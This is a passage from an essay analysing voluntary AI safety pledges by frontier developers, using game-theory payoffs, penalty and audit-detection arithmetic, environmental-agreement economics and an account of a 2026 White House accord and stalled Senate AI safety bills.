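If the penalty is slightly smaller, at 2.5, a company whose rival keeps its promise does better by breaking its own, getting 1.5 instead of 1. But if the rival has already broken its promise, the company does better by keeping its own and losing 2 than by racing and losing 2.5. Each company therefore wants to be the only one that breaks its promise.

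The penalty must be larger still if some breaches go unnoticed. If outsiders catch only one breach in four, the penalty must exceed 12 units, because a company will discount it to a quarter of its size. If each unit in the table is worth $100 million, then even when outsiders catch every breach, the penalty must exceed $300 million, 300 times the maximum fine under SB 53.

If the companies expect to play many rounds, each could also threaten to punish cheating by racing forever. A company that cheats then gets 4 once and nothing afterwards, while an honest company gets 1 every round. Honesty earns at least as much as cheating only if the chance of another round is always at least 75%, which means an average of four or more rounds. A developer that thinks the next model will give it a decisive lead won't expect that many rounds.

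The best objection to this argument is that real companies aren't purely selfish, as Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands and its decision to delay its next model suggest. Customers may also reward caution. If a good reputation made racing alone worth less than 1, two companies that trusted each other could keep their promises without any penalty. Critics can answer that the temptation grows as the race gets closer and the stakes rise, and that Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause.

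### Who signs, and what they agree to

Critics also worry about the companies that stay outside.

Much of the danger from AI comes from the least careful developers. Because signing a pledge is voluntary and careful developers have less to change, they are more likely to sign. Pledges therefore have the least effect on the developers who pose the most danger.

The three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's latest index are mixed evidence for the argument that careless companies don't sign pledges. DeepSeek has signed none of the three shared AI pledges, but Mistral signed the one in Seoul, and xAI signed both that one and the one at the White House in 2026. A careless company may be willing to sign if it expects no consequences for ignoring the terms, so a long list of signatories doesn't prove that the companies on it are cautious.

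Defenders of voluntary pledges can reply that laws also leave out some developers. SB 53 covers only the largest developers, and American officials have little power over a foreign company that doesn't do business in the United States. Companies in the United Arab Emirates and China have signed the Seoul pledge, and no single country's law could easily bind all of its signatories.

Getting more companies to sign can have its own cost.

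A pledge that needs every company's agreement can't include a term that one company refuses. Because companies differ in how much they are willing to do, such a pledge can require only what the least willing company will accept.

*A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) reached a similar result with a mathematical model of companies negotiating with a regulator. The company that takes the hardest line on environmental controls essentially decides the outcome, which the paper calls the "toughest firm principle".

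A government can get more safety work from a voluntary pledge by leaving out the least willing company. Suppose three companies would accept safety work costing $100 million, $60 million and $10 million (invented figures). A pledge that all three will sign can require only $10 million from each, or $30 million in total. A pledge that requires $60 million from each attracts only two companies but produces $120 million of safety work. The third company then does nothing and may take customers from the other two.

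The Seoul AI pledge required more restraint than the 2026 accord, yet many more companies signed it, perhaps because each company could set its own danger thresholds.

### Can a pledge replace a law?

The most serious charge against pledges is that they could make the public less safe than having no pledge at all.

Companies prefer a mild pledge to a strict law. A pledge makes it look as if someone is already dealing with the problem, which weakens demand for a law, so a weak pledge can prevent stronger protection.

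*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) tested the second premise on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Each group read about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict government rules, but only when nearly all companies in an industry had joined.

Voluntary pledges may have very little effect on public support for regulation. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) reports that when three researchers repeated their earlier experiment, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100. But the experiment tested ordinary people, and a pledge can block a law by persuading just a few important legislators.

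There are also cases outside the laboratory. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements led several members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to suspend plans for carbon dioxide taxes.

Even then, it can be hard to tell whether a weak pledge prevented stronger regulation, as critics fear. Lyon argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) that governments may turn to weak voluntary schemes because political opposition has already made stronger measures impossible, in which case the pledge hasn't displaced them. Weak pledges could even provoke legislation; Morar and Trivedi warned in 2023 that ineffective self-regulation might anger Congress into passing badly designed laws.

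### What happened on 29 September 2026

The White House accord looked like a clear example of a pledge replacing a law. On the day six AI companies signed it, a Republican senator stopped a bill that would have required safety reviews.

The AI safety bill discussed in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, which stopped that attempt but didn't kill the bill. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing it.

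The bill was much more demanding than the accord, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). It would have set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, have safety plans, and report security and safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

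No public evidence shows that the accord caused Cruz's objection. Roll Call reports that he objected earlier on the day the accord was released. He may have known that the companies were about to sign something, but Roll Call doesn't include that among his reasons. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and he said Congress shouldn't rush to legislate on AI.

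Negotiations over a different bill had also broken down before the signing. In mid-September, senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. But Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that by 11 September the senators already disagreed about how far to go. Five days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut".

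Early on the morning of the signing, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and his Democratic counterpart, Amy Klobuchar, both said their talks were at a standstill. The accord can't have caused the deadlock, which already existed, and Cruz's objection didn't produce the accord, which the companies had obviously prepared beforehand. Opposition to binding rules from Trump and many Republican leaders better explains both the deadlock and the accord. The White House could offer a pledge without such rules, much as one would expect from Lyon's argument.

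The accord could still make a later law less likely. After the White House meeting, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, praised the companies' "statement of principles" but wouldn't commit to legislation. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies approaching enormous stock market flotations would put restraint ahead of profit. But in the Washington Post that same day, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, called for compulsory testing.

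At least one signatory, OpenAI, had asked for federal rules well before the meeting. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the company published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI signed only to avoid regulation, though a company can want a law on its own terms and also welcome a delay.

Supporters of the accord see it as progress in its own right. Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but acknowledged that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. If companies can set up audits without waiting for Congress, they may learn which checks work before any become law.

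Critics reply that the accord leaves too much open for this to happen reliably. In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) welcomed its call for outside assessment but objected that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, give it a narrow task and publish a favourable report, and it would have kept the same promise as a rival that paid for a thorough examination. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but her criticism is still fair.

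The accord's four points also set no penalty. A company that skipped its audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps the White House's displeasure, but not a fine. Morar and Trivedi had found the same gap in the 2023 pledge and suggested that companies and civil society groups agree on consequences for breaches.

### What would make a promise hold

A company has good reason to refuse a pledge with a heavy penalty if its rivals might not sign. Suppose the penalty in the two-company game is 5, enough to make any signatory hold back. An ordinary pledge binds whoever signs it, but a company could instead sign a conditional commitment that takes effect only if its rival signs too. The table shows what the company gets in each case.

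| Its choice | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the ordinary pledge | 1 | −2 |
| Refuse the ordinary pledge | 4 | 0 |
| Sign the conditional pledge | 1 | 0 |
| Refuse the conditional pledge | 0 | 0 |

The company does better by refusing the ordinary pledge, whatever its rival does. But it never loses by signing the conditional pledge, which binds it only if its rival signs too, and it gains if the rival does sign. The condition removes both the risk of holding back alone and the chance to profit from the rival's restraint.

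A pledge that depends on competitors also signing is harder to arrange with more companies. If it takes effect only when all of them sign, one refusal releases everyone. If five out of six are enough, the sixth can press ahead while the others hold back. Developers in other countries may have to join as well, or the signatories will worry about losing to them. Competitors that agree to delay their products could also face antitrust claims unless the government approves the arrangement.

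A conditional pledge still needs the penalty, and a penalty works only if someone detects breaches. Outside checking helps because the penalty can be smaller when a company is more likely to be caught. In the two-company game, the necessary penalty falls from 12 to about 3.3 if the chance of detection rises from 25% to 90%. Checks that miss most breaches won't allow such a reduction. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, follow defined criteria and submit to independent quality reviews. They also need enough access to the evidence and the freedom to report bad news. She warns that smaller developers won't be able to afford expensive assessments.

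The threat of a law can also make a company accept more than it otherwise would. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) is the seminal work on bargains made under this threat, according to *On Coordination of Abatement* (de Vries, 2011). It describes a regulator and a company that negotiate over how much pollution to cut, knowing that the legislature may impose a law if they fail. Both can gain by settling, because a voluntary agreement gives the company more flexibility and saves the government the trouble of legislating.

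The more likely a law is, the more safety work a company is willing to pledge to avoid it. In a hypothetical example, a law would require 100 units of safety work at $1 million each, while a flexible pledge would let the company do the same work for $800,000 a unit. If the law has a 20% chance of passing, the company expects to pay $20 million without a pledge, so it will accept a pledge of up to 25 units. The government expects 20 units without a pledge, so it gains from anything above that. The two sides can therefore settle on 20 to 25 units. If the law has an 80% chance of passing, they can settle on 80 to 100.

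In their earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), the two economists found that a mutually beneficial agreement always exists when there is only one company, but that the amount of pollution it cuts depends on how likely the law is to pass. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can cut pollution by the amount that is best for society, though this isn't guaranteed. With several companies, an agreement is less likely because each may hope that the others will cut pollution instead.

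This fits the accord fairly well. Congress was deadlocked and the president opposed regulation, so the companies had little to fear from refusing stricter terms, and they promised relatively little. Companies can weaken the threat of a stricter law further by lobbying. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models lobbying on both sides and still finds that an agreement emerges and leaves society better off, but the companies in its model are still bargaining under that threat.

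Pledges can succeed under such a threat even if some companies do nothing. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) gives an example with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. The government wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16 and threatens both firms with a tax of $4 a unit if they fall short. If each cuts 2 units, both earn $96. If one makes the whole cut, it earns $84 and the other still earns $100. The firm that cuts is still better off than if neither did anything, which would leave each with $64 after tax.

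One firm will therefore make the whole cut, since $84 is better than $64, and the other will let it, since $100 is better than $96. Together they meet the target, but the cut costs $16 instead of the $8 it would cost if they shared it. This is acceptable for pollution because one firm's cuts make up for the other's emissions. In AI, one developer's careful testing can't make up for another's release of a dangerous model, so a general threat against the industry may not be enough. Each company would need to face consequences for its own conduct.

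### Promises or rules for everyone?

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that, even if promises need penalties, it may be better to penalise only companies that break them than everyone who behaves unsafely. A regulator that punishes all risk-taking needs to know how dangerous the technology is, which is hard to judge early on, and it may suppress useful work if it guesses wrong.

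In the model, two developers race for about 100 rounds to win a large prize. In each round, a developer either pays for precautions or skips them, which lets it move faster and earn a larger share of the income along the way. If a developer that skips precautions wins, it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies that earn the most.

What happens without any promises or penalties depends on the probability of disaster and on s, the speed of a developer that skips precautions compared with one that takes them. The developers face a collective action problem when:

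> 1 − 1/s < probability of disaster < 1 − 1/(3s)

In most of the paper's examples, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, so this range runs from about 33% to 78%. Within it, both developers would earn more if both took precautions, but they tend to skip them. Above 78%, the danger to their own profits is enough to make them careful. Below 33%, they earn more on average if both skip precautions, which is treated as the better outcome in the model.

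Han and colleagues then let the developers promise each other to take precautions. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and whoever breaks it loses speed. Either the other developer imposes this penalty, which also slows itself down somewhat, or an outside institution does. A developer that refuses to promise can skip precautions without punishment, but then a rival that would have kept its promise skips them too.

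These conditional promises led to more caution in much of the middle range and didn't discourage risk-taking below that range. Punishing everyone who skipped precautions often did discourage risk-taking below it, if the penalty was severe and did the punisher little harm. The results were similar when an institution imposed the penalties. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher just as much, some developers made promises and broke them.

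The paper is sometimes useful to opponents of strict regulation, but it doesn't support pledges without penalties. It also assumes that developers can see who has broken a pledge, which is much harder with real training runs. It counts only the developers' own gains and losses, not the harm to anyone else. With the speed advantage the paper usually assumes, skipping precautions counts as the better outcome in the model when the chance of disaster is 30%. Hardly anyone would accept that if the disaster could kill people who had no part in the race.
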